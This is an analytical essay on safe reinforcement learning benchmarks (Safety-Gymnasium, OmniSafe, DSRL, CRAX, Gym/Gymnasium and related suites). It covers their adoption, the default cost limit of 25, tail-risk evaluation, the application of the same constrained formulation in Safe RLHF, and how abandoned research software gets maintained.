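The clearest case is DSRL, a collection of 38 datasets of recorded data for offline safe RL, each for a different task. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, released it because the usual offline datasets did not account for safety. According to the project's GitHub page, *DSRL*, the ordinary installation command also installs Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, a suite built on another physics simulator, while the driving simulator MetaDrive needs a separate command. Researchers who install DSRL for its data therefore also get Peking University's Safety-Gymnasium without having chosen it.

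More than half of the DSRL datasets come from Safety-Gymnasium environments. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) lists 21 of them, 16 from two robots (Point and Car) on four tasks at two levels of difficulty and five from velocity tasks. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the whole DSRL collection, and *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses DSRL's data and takes baseline results from the DSRL paper. All three research teams may have used Safety-Gymnasium without ever comparing it with alternatives.

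Liu and colleagues took the tasks but not the interface. In DSRL's example code, users look up the cost in the dictionary of extra information, as they did in Safety Gym, rather than getting it as a separate value.

Recorded data also gives people a reason to leave the environments unchanged. If someone changed how Point moves, researchers would be testing new agents in a slightly different environment from the one in the recordings. The lack of commits since 2024 therefore partly benefits DSRL's users, as long as the package still installs.

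OmniSafe has influenced how some researchers outside robotics set up their problems. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), from Purdue University and ExxonMobil, introduced nine environments for operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Their tasks include running power stations, blending fuels and managing stock in a supply chain. Earlier packages of such problems typically subtracted a penalty from the reward when the agent broke a constraint. The SafeOR-Gym environments instead report a separate cost, as OmniSafe's interface requires. The researchers tested them with several of OmniSafe's on-policy algorithms, which handled some tasks and did badly on others.

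OmniSafe's interface requires designers to divide consequences into reward and cost but gives no guidance on how to do it, so they have to use their own judgement. In the SafeOR-Gym environment for switching generators on and off, failing to meet electricity demand reduces the reward, so an agent can accept a shortage if that saves enough money. In the environment for planning new generators and power lines, the same failure counts as a cost, so the agent has to keep shortages within a limit.

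*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides piano-playing tasks for up to five simulated robot hands and is compatible with OmniSafe and three general RL libraries. Its 480 safe-RL settings assign costs to events such as hands colliding or an "injured" thumb using too much power. It is weaker evidence of independent uptake because its corresponding author, Shangding Gu, wrote the 2021 paper on multi-agent safety with Yang, and members of the Peking University group helped to write CUP, one of the four safe-RL algorithms in the main comparison.

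*CRAX*, a rival benchmark from Eindhoven University of Technology, uses OmniSafe to check its own work. It has navigation and velocity tasks based on those in Safety-Gymnasium, most of them made harder. One task, in which the Ant robot runs under a speed limit, should match the original closely. *CRAX* compares OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian, trained on the original task with default settings, with its own PPO-Lagrangian, trained on the new version. Both reached a reward of about 3,000 with costs around 25, though training on the new version took roughly half as many steps.

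Researchers have used the algorithm libraries less consistently than the environments. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) ran all its benchmarking experiments in OmniSafe, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) compared a new method with SafePO's versions of older ones. By contrast, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) kept the Safety-Gymnasium tasks but put nearly all the algorithms into one new code base. The aim was for differences in results to come from the methods and not the surrounding software, which is a good reason to avoid even a well-maintained library.

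### Where the limit of 25 came from

The default cost threshold of 25 per 1,000-step episode has become close to a convention. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, an agent can spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe and still stay within the threshold.

Ray and colleagues listed a cost limit of 25 among their experimental settings in 2019 without giving a reason. Four years later, Ji and colleagues ran their benchmark with the same limit and divided the costs in their results tables by it, so that 1.00 marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. By November 2026, *SGPC*, which introduces a new way to train off-policy agents safely, referred to 25 simply as the "default cost limit".

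The threshold affects training as well as the final score. A Lagrangian method looks for a policy, with parameters θ, and a penalty λ, called the multiplier, that solve

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big)$$

Here J_r and J_c are the average reward and cost per episode, and d is the threshold. The algorithm changes θ to increase this expression and changes λ to decrease it. The slope with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so an update with step size η is

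$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

Suppose a robot's average cost is 20 and η is 0.01. With a threshold of 25, λ falls by 0.05 and the robot can take slightly more risk, whereas with a threshold of 15, λ rises by 0.05 and the robot has to be more careful. The same behaviour leads to opposite corrections, depending only on the threshold the researcher chose beforehand.

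With a threshold of 0, the multiplier can never fall, because costs are never negative. *SB-TRPO* used this threshold because it aimed for agents that almost never do anything unsafe, and it kept SafePO's default settings for the older algorithms. Ji and colleagues had tested those algorithms at a threshold of 25, where the multiplier can also fall. The comparison is reasonable for a user who needs zero cost, but it may understate how well the older algorithms could perform with settings chosen for that threshold.

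Offline researchers don't all use a limit of 25 either. The DSRL protocol scores each method at three thresholds. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a limit of 10 in some extra tests, following an earlier paper's set-up. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, kept 25 but questioned whether the test should be an average.

| Later work | Limit per episode | Connection with the Peking University code |
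|---|---|---|
| *SGPC* | 25, then 15 and 5 | Safety-Gymnasium tasks |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 25 | Safety-Gymnasium tasks |
| *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* | 25 | Safety-Gymnasium tasks |
| *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* | 25 for hazards, 20 for pillars | OmniSafe |
| *CRAX* | 25, then 15 and 35 | tasks adapted from Safety-Gymnasium |
| *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* | 10 in the extra tests | Safety-Gymnasium tasks |
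| *SB-TRPO* | 0 | Safety-Gymnasium tasks, SafePO algorithms |

These seven works aren't a random sample, so we can't use the five that set a limit of 25 to estimate a percentage for the field. Researchers also have a sensible reason to keep that limit, since papers that use different limits are hard to compare.

A cost limit of 25 may be somewhat stricter in Safety-Gymnasium than it was in Safety Gym. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, a step had a cost of 1 no matter how many unsafe things happened in it. Tetteh and Fleming describe the cost in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks as a sum over the types of violation, so a robot that hits a moving object while standing in a hazard would incur a cost of 2. The difference probably matters only on tasks with several kinds of danger, since *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* reports that every step had a cost of either 0 or 1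 on all ten of its tasks. The paper's method turns each cost into a yes-or-no signal, which loses no information on those tasks but would lose some wherever costs vary in size.

### What happens at 15 and 35

The CRAX developers tested the effect of the limit by training PPO-Lagrangian at 15, 25 and 35. The algorithm adapted to each limit in every environment, but lowering the limit from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than raising it to 35 gained. If the field had settled on 15, the same algorithm would look noticeably worse, and at 35 it would look only a little better.

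*CRAX* varies the limit for only one algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether a different number would change which algorithm comes out ahead. The main results suggest it easily could. *CRAX* counts a win for whichever algorithm earns the most reward with a cost under 25. On the easiest level of the task in which Point drives to a goal, the algorithm FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9 and got the win. Both algorithms had been aiming for a cost of 25 and landed within 0.1 of it, so using that target as a strict pass mark makes the result partly luck.

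The developers also kept the limit at 25 for episodes of very different lengths. If each unsafe step cost 1, this would allow one unsafe step in eight in their 200-step robot-arm task and one in 80 in the 2,000-step velocity tasks. The limit had no effect on the easiest level of two other tasks, because even plain PPO averaged costs of only 15.0 and 20.2. None of this is a mistake, since *CRAX* lets users set their own limit, but it shows how a number chosen for 1,000-step navigation tasks can be reused in tasks where it is a stricter or looser limit.

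### What the average leaves out

An agent's average cost can be within the limit even if some episodes go very badly. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of an agent that has no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of another ten. Its average cost is 10, well under the limit, and the Lagrangian update is the same as for an agent with a cost of 10 in every episode.

They then tested trained agents on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, using five standard algorithms, and averaged the cost of the worst tenth of each agent's episodes. The results ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of these agents also exceeded the limit on average, so they failed both the ordinary test and the stricter one. Only CPO on the simplest task clearly passed the first and failed the second. Its average cost was 19, within the limit, but its worst episodes averaged 139. It also earned a reward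 of only 2.9, while the best algorithms earned about 25. Each result comes from at most four training runs, so the exact multiples could easily change.

Stricter constraints didn't solve the problem on the simplest navigation task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four types, including one that lets the agent see how much of its budget remains and one that bases the penalty on the worst recent episodes. With each, the agent stopped earning reward before its worst episodes came within the limit. On two velocity tasks, however, several methods controlled the worst episodes without losing reward, and even ordinary Lagrangian methods did so when trained with a lower limit.

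A researcher who tested only on velocity tasks could therefore conclude that rare disasters are fairly easy to prevent, while one who tested only on navigation tasks could conclude the opposite. Whoever chooses the tasks in the standard package has some influence over which conclusion people reach.

### OpenAI's agenda or the group's

The expected-cost rule came from OpenAI, but Ray and colleagues also considered others. They pointed out that a CMDP could also limit the probability of a bad episode, or the average cost of the worst episodes, which is the measure Tetteh and Fleming used seven years later. Ray and colleagues limited expected cost in their own experiments, and later researchers mostly copied those experiments.

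Many of the tasks are OpenAI's as well. Of the 21 DSRL datasets based on Safety-Gymnasium, 12 have the Point or Car robot reach goals, press buttons or push boxes, as in the 2019 benchmark. Researchers who compare algorithms on these datasets are still working on a problem that OpenAI set, and probably would be if someone else had repaired the code. In this respect, the Peking University group has prolonged OpenAI's research agenda after OpenAI lost interest in it.

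The other nine datasets are better evidence of the group's own influence. Four use the Circle task, which OpenAI included in its code for debugging but left out of its benchmark. Five are velocity tasks, which researchers previously set up themselves. Both kinds of task came into wide use once the group put them in a standard package. *SGPC* combines velocity and navigation tasks. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* uses six velocity tasks and four navigation tasks, and *EpiFlow* (2026), a method for offline learning, uses five velocity tasks and three with the Car robot. *CRAX* has its own versions of Circle and the velocity tasks.

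The group's more original additions have had less influence. These works show no sign of the building-site and racetrack scenes, the Racecar robot or the two hands throwing a ball. The latest vision and robot-hand tasks have to be downloaded separately, which probably discouraged their use. Xu and colleagues limit how far finger joints can move, much as the group did in its robot-hand tasks, but they started from RoboPianist, an earlier piano-playing benchmark, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

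Researchers adopted only the additions they already wanted. The group seems to have influenced the field mostly by deciding which existing practices became official, and much less by proposing new research problems.

The emphasis has also moved from safe exploration during training, the main concern of Ray and colleagues at OpenAI, towards the safety of the trained agent. They recommended reporting the average cost per step over the whole of training, alongside the final reward and cost. Ji and colleagues leave this average out of their results tables, although they do chart how far costs strayed from the limit during training. *SGPC* and Tetteh and Fleming both score agents after training. *CRAX* reports violations during training, but mostly in an appendix. The layout of the standard benchmark's tables may have encouraged this shift, but so may the use of simulators for nearly all of this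 training, since unsafe behaviour there harms nobody.

Machine learning researchers commonly concentrate on a few benchmarks. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) used records from the website Papers With Code to track which datasets researchers used from 2015 to 2020. Research communities working on the same task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets over that period. More than half of all recorded uses involved datasets from twelve institutions. Yoo and colleagues' review of driving datasets found a similar imbalance in citations.

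Koch and colleagues' results make it plausible that a group in charge of a popular benchmark has unusual influence, but the study counted which datasets people used and didn't examine whether their maintainers had changed anything. There is no comparable count for safe RL. *CRAX* calls Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe RL with continuous control, but gives no figures. That position isn't secure, since the same paper introduces a competitor.

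### The same constraint in language models

PKU-Alignment's best-known language-model project, Safe RLHF, uses the same formal model as its robot benchmarks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates that preference into helpfulness and harmlessness, and people compare answers on each. The helpfulness comparisons train a model that assigns rewards, and the harmlessness comparisons train one that assigns costs. The language model then learns to maximize its reward while keeping its average cost under a limit, and a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty on cost.

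Ray and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They suggested that researchers could learn costs from human data, and they listed misleading answers about medical emergencies among the harms that safe exploration should prevent. They also expected learned constraints to carry over between tasks better than learned rewards, because a rule such as not hitting people applies whatever job a robot is doing.

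The limit is harder to interpret for a language model. Steps inside a hazard are easy to count, but a trained cost model produces a score with no obvious unit, so there is no equivalent of 25 unsafe steps. Averaging is also still a problem, because a language model could offset a few dangerous answers with many harmless ones.

Ecosyste.ms records that the group created the Safe RLHF repository on 15 May 2023. That was the day before it posted the OmniSafe preprint and about four months before NeurIPS accepted the Safety-Gymnasium paper. These dates don't support the conclusion well that the benchmarks earned the group its place in language-model research, because it can't have been relying on the reputation of two papers it hadn't yet published. Its earlier safe-RL papers may have helped.

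The expertise clearly carried over, since six of the eight *Safe RLHF* authors also co-wrote the OmniSafe paper. But different people did most of the programming. Xuehai Pan, who made only a small share of the early commits to Safety-Gymnasium, made 88 of the 111 commits to Safe RLHF. Borong Zhang and Jiayi Zhou, the main contributors to the safe-RL repositories, have no Safe RLHF commits under their names and did not co-write the *Safe RLHF* paper. Both co-wrote the group's long survey of AI alignment, so they had some part in the new direction.

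Some of the attention may have gone the other way, from the group's newer language-model work to the older subject of safe RL. In early 2026 Safe RLHF had 1,593 stars on GitHub, more than either OmniSafe or Safety-Gymnasium. In the introduction to the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues explain why safe RL matters by citing *Safe RLHF* and another of the group's language-model papers as evidence that it can make such models less toxic.

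The benchmark work most likely gave the group practice with constrained training and a formal model it could apply as soon as language models became the more attractive subject. It is unknown whether the work also brought collaborators, funding or invitations. The group's maintenance habits didn't change much with its new project, Safe RLHF, which by April 2026 had gone a year without a commit.

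## What happened where others took over abandoned environments

The Peking University group rebuilt Safety Gym without any known help from OpenAI, and its updates to the rebuilt version became rare within two years. That could be typical of university groups, or of research software in general. Gym is the most useful comparison, because OpenAI neglected it at about the same time as Safety Gym but let someone else take it over.

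### Gym changes hands

OpenAI released Gym in 2016. The library gives environments a common interface, so researchers can run the same learning code on many tasks, and it includes some standard tasks. In its October 2022 announcement, the Farama Foundation said that OpenAI had put few resources into Gym after the release and that maintenance had stopped completely by late 2020. Gym stayed popular, with more than 43 million installations and more than 32,000 GitHub projects using it by the time of the announcement.

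In early 2021 OpenAI gave control of the Gym repository to a group of outside volunteers. They had just built PettingZoo, a counterpart to Gym for tasks with several agents. Its 13 contributors had spent a year on it, creating or standardising about 60 environments. When the volunteers took over Gym, it often wouldn't install correctly. They fixed that, dropped several outdated dependencies, built the first full documentation website and redesigned the core interface. By their own account, Gym saw more development in less than two years than in the five years after its release.

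OpenAI's only known contribution was permission. This probably required very little of the company, and users could keep the same package name and repository address. Safety Gym's users had also offered fixes, but nobody outside OpenAI could accept them.

The volunteers announced the Farama Foundation, a US nonprofit, on 25 October 2022, and have maintained Gym's code since then under the name Gymnasium. They argued for a neutral body partly because environments need more upkeep than datasets. A collection of labelled images works with almost any image-recognition program, but an environment is a program that must be updated for new operating systems and versions of Python. Separate groups or individuals owned most of the field's environments, so maintenance could stop whenever one person quit or burned out, or a company closed.

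The usual remedy for abandoned open-source software is a fork, where someone copies the code and develops it independently. The foundation argued that forks work badly for benchmarks because researchers need to use exactly the same version to compare results. It proposed instead to bring many libraries under one nonprofit, as the Linux Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation do for other software.

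Gymnasium is itself a fork, which is in tension with this argument. The foundation said it wanted a neutral owner for the code and some permissions it lacked in OpenAI's repository. It also took care not to split the field. Gymnasium 0.26.2 was essentially the same as Gym 0.26.2, most users only had to change one line of code, and OpenAI was understood to have no plans to develop Gym further. A fork does the most harm when people keep developing both versions, and that was unlikely here.

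Gymnasium also kept Gym's rule for version numbers. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain that every environment has a number in its name, which developers should raise after any change to the environment's behaviour. Researchers can then see from the names alone that two papers used different versions of a task. The rule only helps if people follow it, and someone who alters a private copy can easily leave the number unchanged.

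### Who does Farama's work, and who pays

In 2022 the Farama Foundation wrote that volunteers had done all the work so far. It asked for donations so that its key developers, especially those who managed other contributors, could work full time. In *About*, a more recent page, the foundation still asks for money to fund full-time engineering.

The Farama Foundation's *Donations* names eight major donors, including Google, Hugging Face, Amazon Web Services and the programmer John Carmack, and explains that donations pay developers to maintain and write libraries. Sponsorship levels run from $10,000 to $150,000 a year, and a sponsor at the highest level can put its name in an employee's job title, such as "Google Maintainer of Gymnasium". Small gifts seem to add little, since the foundation receives one dollar a week from one person through the donation site Liberapay. The foundation doesn't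 publish how much each donor gave or whether the donations continue, so it is unclear how many people it pays now or whether any of them work full time.

Farama Foundation's *Team* page lists 19 core members. Thirteen appear with a university, five with a company, and only the chief executive, Jordan Terry, with Farama itself. The list is probably old, because it places one member at Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023. The *About* page gives the number as 12, so the team may have shrunk, or the foundation may now define core members more narrowly. Most of the 19 seem to have earned their living outside Farama, many of them at universities. Like the Peking University project, Farama depends on academics, but it draws them from many institutions.

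The Farama Foundation counts 834 contributors across all its projects. Farama Foundation's *gymnasium*, a record on Ecosyste.ms, lists 538 for Gymnasium alone. That figure includes OpenAI employees who wrote Gym before the handover, such as Greg Brockman and John Schulman, because the volunteers kept the old change history. Recent work is a fairer measure, and in the year ending around spring 2025, 77 people made 163 commits, with the most active person making roughly a quarter of them.

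A few people still do much of the work on Gymnasium. Two accounts opened 380 of its 713 pull requests, or 53%. Losing both would hurt the project badly, but dozens of other people have recently changed the code and could take over parts of it.

The volunteers eventually published a paper too. After the 2024 preprint, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) published *Gymnasium*, which has 16 authors, in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, more than four years after the handover. In the preprint, they devote a section to "novel features", including faster ways to run many copies of an environment at once. A paper can't have been much of an incentive for people who had already worked for years without one, although the section fits the idea that maintainers need something new to publish. They also kept working after the paper was published, and released Gymnasium 1.3.0 in 2026.

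### A suite that closed and one that found new people

Sven Gronauer, then at the Technical University of Munich, created the Bullet-Safety-Gym repository in March 2021. He used the free Bullet physics simulator because MuJoCo still required a paid licence. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2021) combines four agents, including a drone, with four tasks to make 16 environments. In one task the agent has to reach a series of goals, as in Safety Gym. Gronauer evidently knew of other suites, since the README has a section headed "Yet another Gym?"

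Gronauer later marked the project as archived, as OpenAI had done with Safety Gym, but linked to Safety-Gymnasium and Safe-Control-Gym as "actively maintained" alternatives. Safety-Gymnasium's repository dates from January 2023 and the last recorded upload to Gronauer's project was on 7 July 2023, so the notice almost certainly went up between those dates. The Peking University group was then releasing new versions of Safety-Gymnasium regularly. The description of Safety-Gymnasium as actively maintained is now out of date, and an archived README is unlikely to change.

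Nobody took over the code, and there is no record of who paid for the work. But Gronauer told users that the project had ended. OpenAI could have done the same for Safety Gym with one more line in its README. Gronauer's suite stayed in use after it was archived because the DSRL collection of offline datasets installs it alongside Safety-Gymnasium.

The other suite that Gronauer recommended, Safe-Control-Gym, comes from the Dynamic Systems Lab at the University of Toronto. It simulates a quadrotor drone and a cart that balances a pole. It also supplies their equations of motion, so researchers can compare RL with older control methods that need those equations. The lab didn't take over the suite from anyone, but it is a useful comparison because it is a university project about as old as Safety-Gymnasium and it lasted longer.

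The Ecosyste.ms record for utiasDSL's *safe-control-gym* repository listed 448 commits under 20 names. Several people appear under more than one address, so there are about 15 individual contributors. Federico Pizarro Bejarano made 155 commits and Jacopo Panerati 146, together two thirds of the total. Panerati co-wrote the 2022 paper that introduced the suite, but Pizarro Bejarano and Catherine Glossop, who made the third-highest number of commits, did not.

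The lab therefore found new people to do much of the work, which the Peking University group apparently did not manage to do for Safety-Gymnasium. It is unclear what the newcomers got in return. They may have used the suite in their own research, which would have given them a reason to keep it working.

In the latest year on record for Safe-Control-Gym, which probably ended in mid-2025, seven people opened 30 pull requests and the lab merged 14. Users opened 11 issues, and issues took an average of two months to close. That is slower than Safety-Gymnasium in its busy first year, but people were still maintaining the project. Safe-Control-Gym also depends on an ageing release series of Gymnasium, 0.28. Its funding is not stated, and no later figures are available, so its condition at the end of 2026 is unknown.

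One university suite outlasted the other, possibly because the Toronto lab still works on robot control while the Peking University group turned to language models. A lab that uses its own benchmark every week will notice when it breaks. This is a guess based on only two labs, but it would explain the difference even if both groups cared equally about their users.

### CRAX rebuilds the benchmark for speed

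CRAX, the 2026 benchmark from Eindhoven, is the next rebuild, this time for speed. Safety-Gymnasium simulates most of its robots on a computer's main processor, so the graphics processor that trains the agent often has to wait. CRAX uses MuJoCo XLA, a version of MuJoCo that can simulate thousands of robots at once on the graphics processor.

The *CRAX* paper claims that training is up to 200 times as fast as on comparable benchmarks, but its direct comparison with Safety-Gymnasium measured only simulation speed, on three tasks and identical hardware. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with few parallel environments, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, and the machine ran out of memory above 256 environments. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second on one task and a million on the other two, or 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak.

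The standard CRAX training run has 500 million steps, which would take at least seven hours to simulate at Safety-Gymnasium's best speed and a little over eight minutes at a million steps per second. The developers estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks, would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. They used an H100, an expensive data-centre chip, so simulations would probably run slower on a student's ordinary graphics card.

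Faster simulation lets researchers repeat experiments that they could previously run only a few times. The developers trained each algorithm 20 times on eight tasks, changing only the random seed, and measured how uncertain the average score would be with fewer runs. With two runs, the margin of error was about 90% of the average score. It fell to 40% with three and 22% with five. OpenAI used three runs per environment for its original Safety Gym results. The margins would differ on those tasks, but small differences between algorithms in the older benchmarks are probably even less meaningful than they seemed.

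The developers also found that one general training setting could change the ranking. On the task in which Point pushes a block, three algorithms based on PPO earned rewards of 25 to 34 with the default setting. Lowering the limit on how far each update can change the policy raised their rewards to about 81, well above that of FOCOPS, which had been ahead. If an older benchmark tested each algorithm with only one set of settings, its ranking could easily have reflected those settings rather than the algorithms.

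### Why the new scores don't match the old ones

The CRAX developers deliberately made most of the tasks they took from Safety-Gymnasium harder. The Goal task has denser obstacles of mixed shapes inside a walled arena. In the harder levels of Push, the block's target location moves. The developers warn that scores on Goal and Push can't be compared with published Safety-Gymnasium results, although the task names are almost the same.

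Even the one check of CRAX against the original, on Ant's speed-limit task, found a close but not exact match. This was the easiest task to reproduce because it consists of a standard robot and a single number, a limit of 2.62 metres per second. Over ten training runs in each benchmark, final rewards and costs were similar, but agents learned faster in CRAX.

Some of the remaining differences arise because the two versions of MuJoCo calculate contacts differently. Others come from the training code. At the start of training, agents in Safety-Gymnasium scored about −175 and those in CRAX about −10, but the gap closed as the agents learned. OmniSafe, which trained the Safety-Gymnasium agents, lets an untrained agent output commands far beyond its motors' limits, and the environment penalises these commands before the simulator reduces them to within those limits. CRAX limits the commands before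 penalising them.

The developers reasonably call this a sanity check. It shows that one inherited task behaves much as it did before, at least with one algorithm. To get the match, they had to turn off CRAX's default reward rescaling and shorten episodes from the default 2,000 steps to 1,000. Anyone who runs even this task with the default settings will therefore get scores on a different scale.

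CRAX's eight tasks don't include Button, which was still unsolved in the Peking University results, or any multi-agent tasks. A list of settings in the paper still gives an episode length for Button, so the developers may have built a version and dropped it. Peking University didn't hand the project over, and didn't need to, because Safety-Gymnasium's code is public and still installs. The paper doesn't state who funded the work, and CRAX is too new for anyone to know how long its developers will maintain it.

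### One task for one paper

Researchers don't always rebuild a whole benchmark. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for training a robot in simulation so that it stays safe in the real world. At each step, the method calculates what would happen next in several simulators with slightly different physics, and adds to the safety penalty where they disagree. The researchers, most of them at ETH Zurich, tested it on a real race car, a real four-legged robot and several simulated tasks, including PointGoal2, the hardest version of Safety Gym's Goal task for the Point robot.

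The researchers ran their experiments on MuJoCo XLA, as the CRAX developers did later. Safety Gym's own code can't run on it, so somebody must have ported at least this task. The port suited their purpose because the method needs many simulations at once and they wanted to change physical properties, such as a robot's mass, between training and testing. Swiss, European and American research grants paid for the project as a whole, but nothing suggests that anyone received money to turn the port into a package for other people.

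*CRAX* doesn't cite *SPiDR*, so two European groups apparently rebuilt much the same task separately, for the same simulator and within about a year of each other. A shared, maintained version might have saved one of them the work, but it might also have suited neither, since the Zurich researchers needed adjustable physics and the Eindhoven developers wanted a harder task.

### Copies of copies

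Other researchers copied Safety Gym into the repository with their own code. *CAL* (zifanwu, 2024), the code for a paper on safe RL by Zifan Wu and colleagues, includes a complete `safety-gym` folder with OpenAI's robots, tests and file of reference scores. Users install the benchmark from this folder but still have to install mujoco-py separately.

Wu and colleagues copied the folder's environment code from the repository for CVPO, an earlier algorithm whose developers had modified OpenAI's Safety Gym to speed up training. The tasks still have OpenAI's names, such as Safexp-PointButton1-v0, and readers will find out what changed only if they follow the instructions to an appendix of the CVPO paper.

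Wu and colleagues ran every algorithm in their comparison on this version, so the comparison is fair. Problems arise when another paper compares their scores with scores from the original Safety Gym or from Safety-Gymnasium.

A private copy preserves exactly what the researchers used, can't be broken by someone else's update, and doesn't commit them to supporting other users, so it may be the sensible choice for a single paper. Zuxin Liu, who led the work on CVPO, later led the DSRL project, which uses Safety-Gymnasium as an ordinary installed package. That change of approach fits the idea that people keep private copies mainly because no shared version works, but one person's example is weak evidence. These two repositories also don't show how common private copies are.

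### Continuity, comparable results and workload

| Software | Who continued or rebuilt it | Handover | Funding | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | volunteers, later the Farama Foundation | control of the repository | donations, amounts unpublished | active in 2026 |
| Safety Gym | Peking University group | none known | Chinese research grants | few updates since 2024 |
| Safety Gym, one task | *SPiDR* researchers | none known | research grants | part of one project |
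| Safety Gym, private copies | developers of CVPO and CAL | none known | not stated | kept with each paper's code |
| Safety-Gymnasium, some tasks | Eindhoven researchers (CRAX) | none known | not stated | new in 2026 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | nobody | links to other suites | not stated | archived |
| Safe-Control-Gym | the original Toronto lab | not needed | not stated | active in 2025 |

Gym had the smoothest transition, probably in large part because of the handover. The volunteers could repair the package people already used, so they didn't have to persuade anyone to switch until they had been in charge for well over a year. The Peking University group had to attract users to a new package from the beginning, which gave it one reason to add features and publish a paper.

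The handover also helped keep results comparable. The volunteers began with the same code and could change one thing at a time, while a group that rebuilds an environment on another simulator changes many things at once, some by accident. Some changes are useful, though. The CRAX developers wanted harder tasks, and if a benchmark never changes, researchers end up measuring how well they have tuned their algorithms to it. But each rebuilding of Safety Gym has produced scores that can't be compared directly with older ones, and researchers have had to run the old algorithms again to make the comparison.

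Workload is harder to compare because the figures cover different periods. The most active person made about 25% of Gymnasium's commits in a recent year, 35% of Safe-Control-Gym's over its whole history, and 60% of Safety-Gymnasium's in its first year. Gymnasium's maintainers have far more to do, with 95 new issues and 215 pull requests in a year, but the issues from that year that had closed were open for an average of only seven days. More people share the work, and some have done so since 2021.

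The size of the user base could explain much of this. Gymnasium had 4.8 million downloads in one month of 2025, about 1,750 times as many as Safety-Gymnasium had in a month of 2026. If people contributed to both at the same rate per download, Gymnasium's 77 contributors a year would correspond to one every 23 years for Safety-Gymnasium. The real rate is clearly higher, partly because automated systems inflate Gymnasium's download figure, but a specialised benchmark can't expect as many contributors as Gymnasium gets. Big donors also have less reason to pay for it.

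These cases can't show how much it matters what kind of group takes over an environment. There are only a handful, and they are known because somebody released something. A student who tried to revive a benchmark and gave up, or a company that offered its code to outsiders and found no takers, would leave little or no trace. Gym's volunteers may also have been unusually capable, since they had already built a large library together. If OpenAI had offered Safety Gym to outsiders in 2021, perhaps nobody would have wanted it.

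Still, universities seem able to maintain software, since academics make up most of Farama's listed core team and a Toronto lab kept its suite going for years. Safety-Gymnasium's weakness is that it depends on one group whose main interest has moved elsewhere, and no outsider is known to have the authority to take over.

A foundation could reduce that risk by maintaining small benchmarks alongside large ones. Farama already does this for other specialised environments, and in 2022 it invited the owners of widely used RL software to get in touch. There is no record that the Peking University group did. Joining would also have had a technical drawback, because Farama standardises its projects on a common interface that Safety-Gymnasium's main six-value version doesn't follow, though the five-value version would fit.
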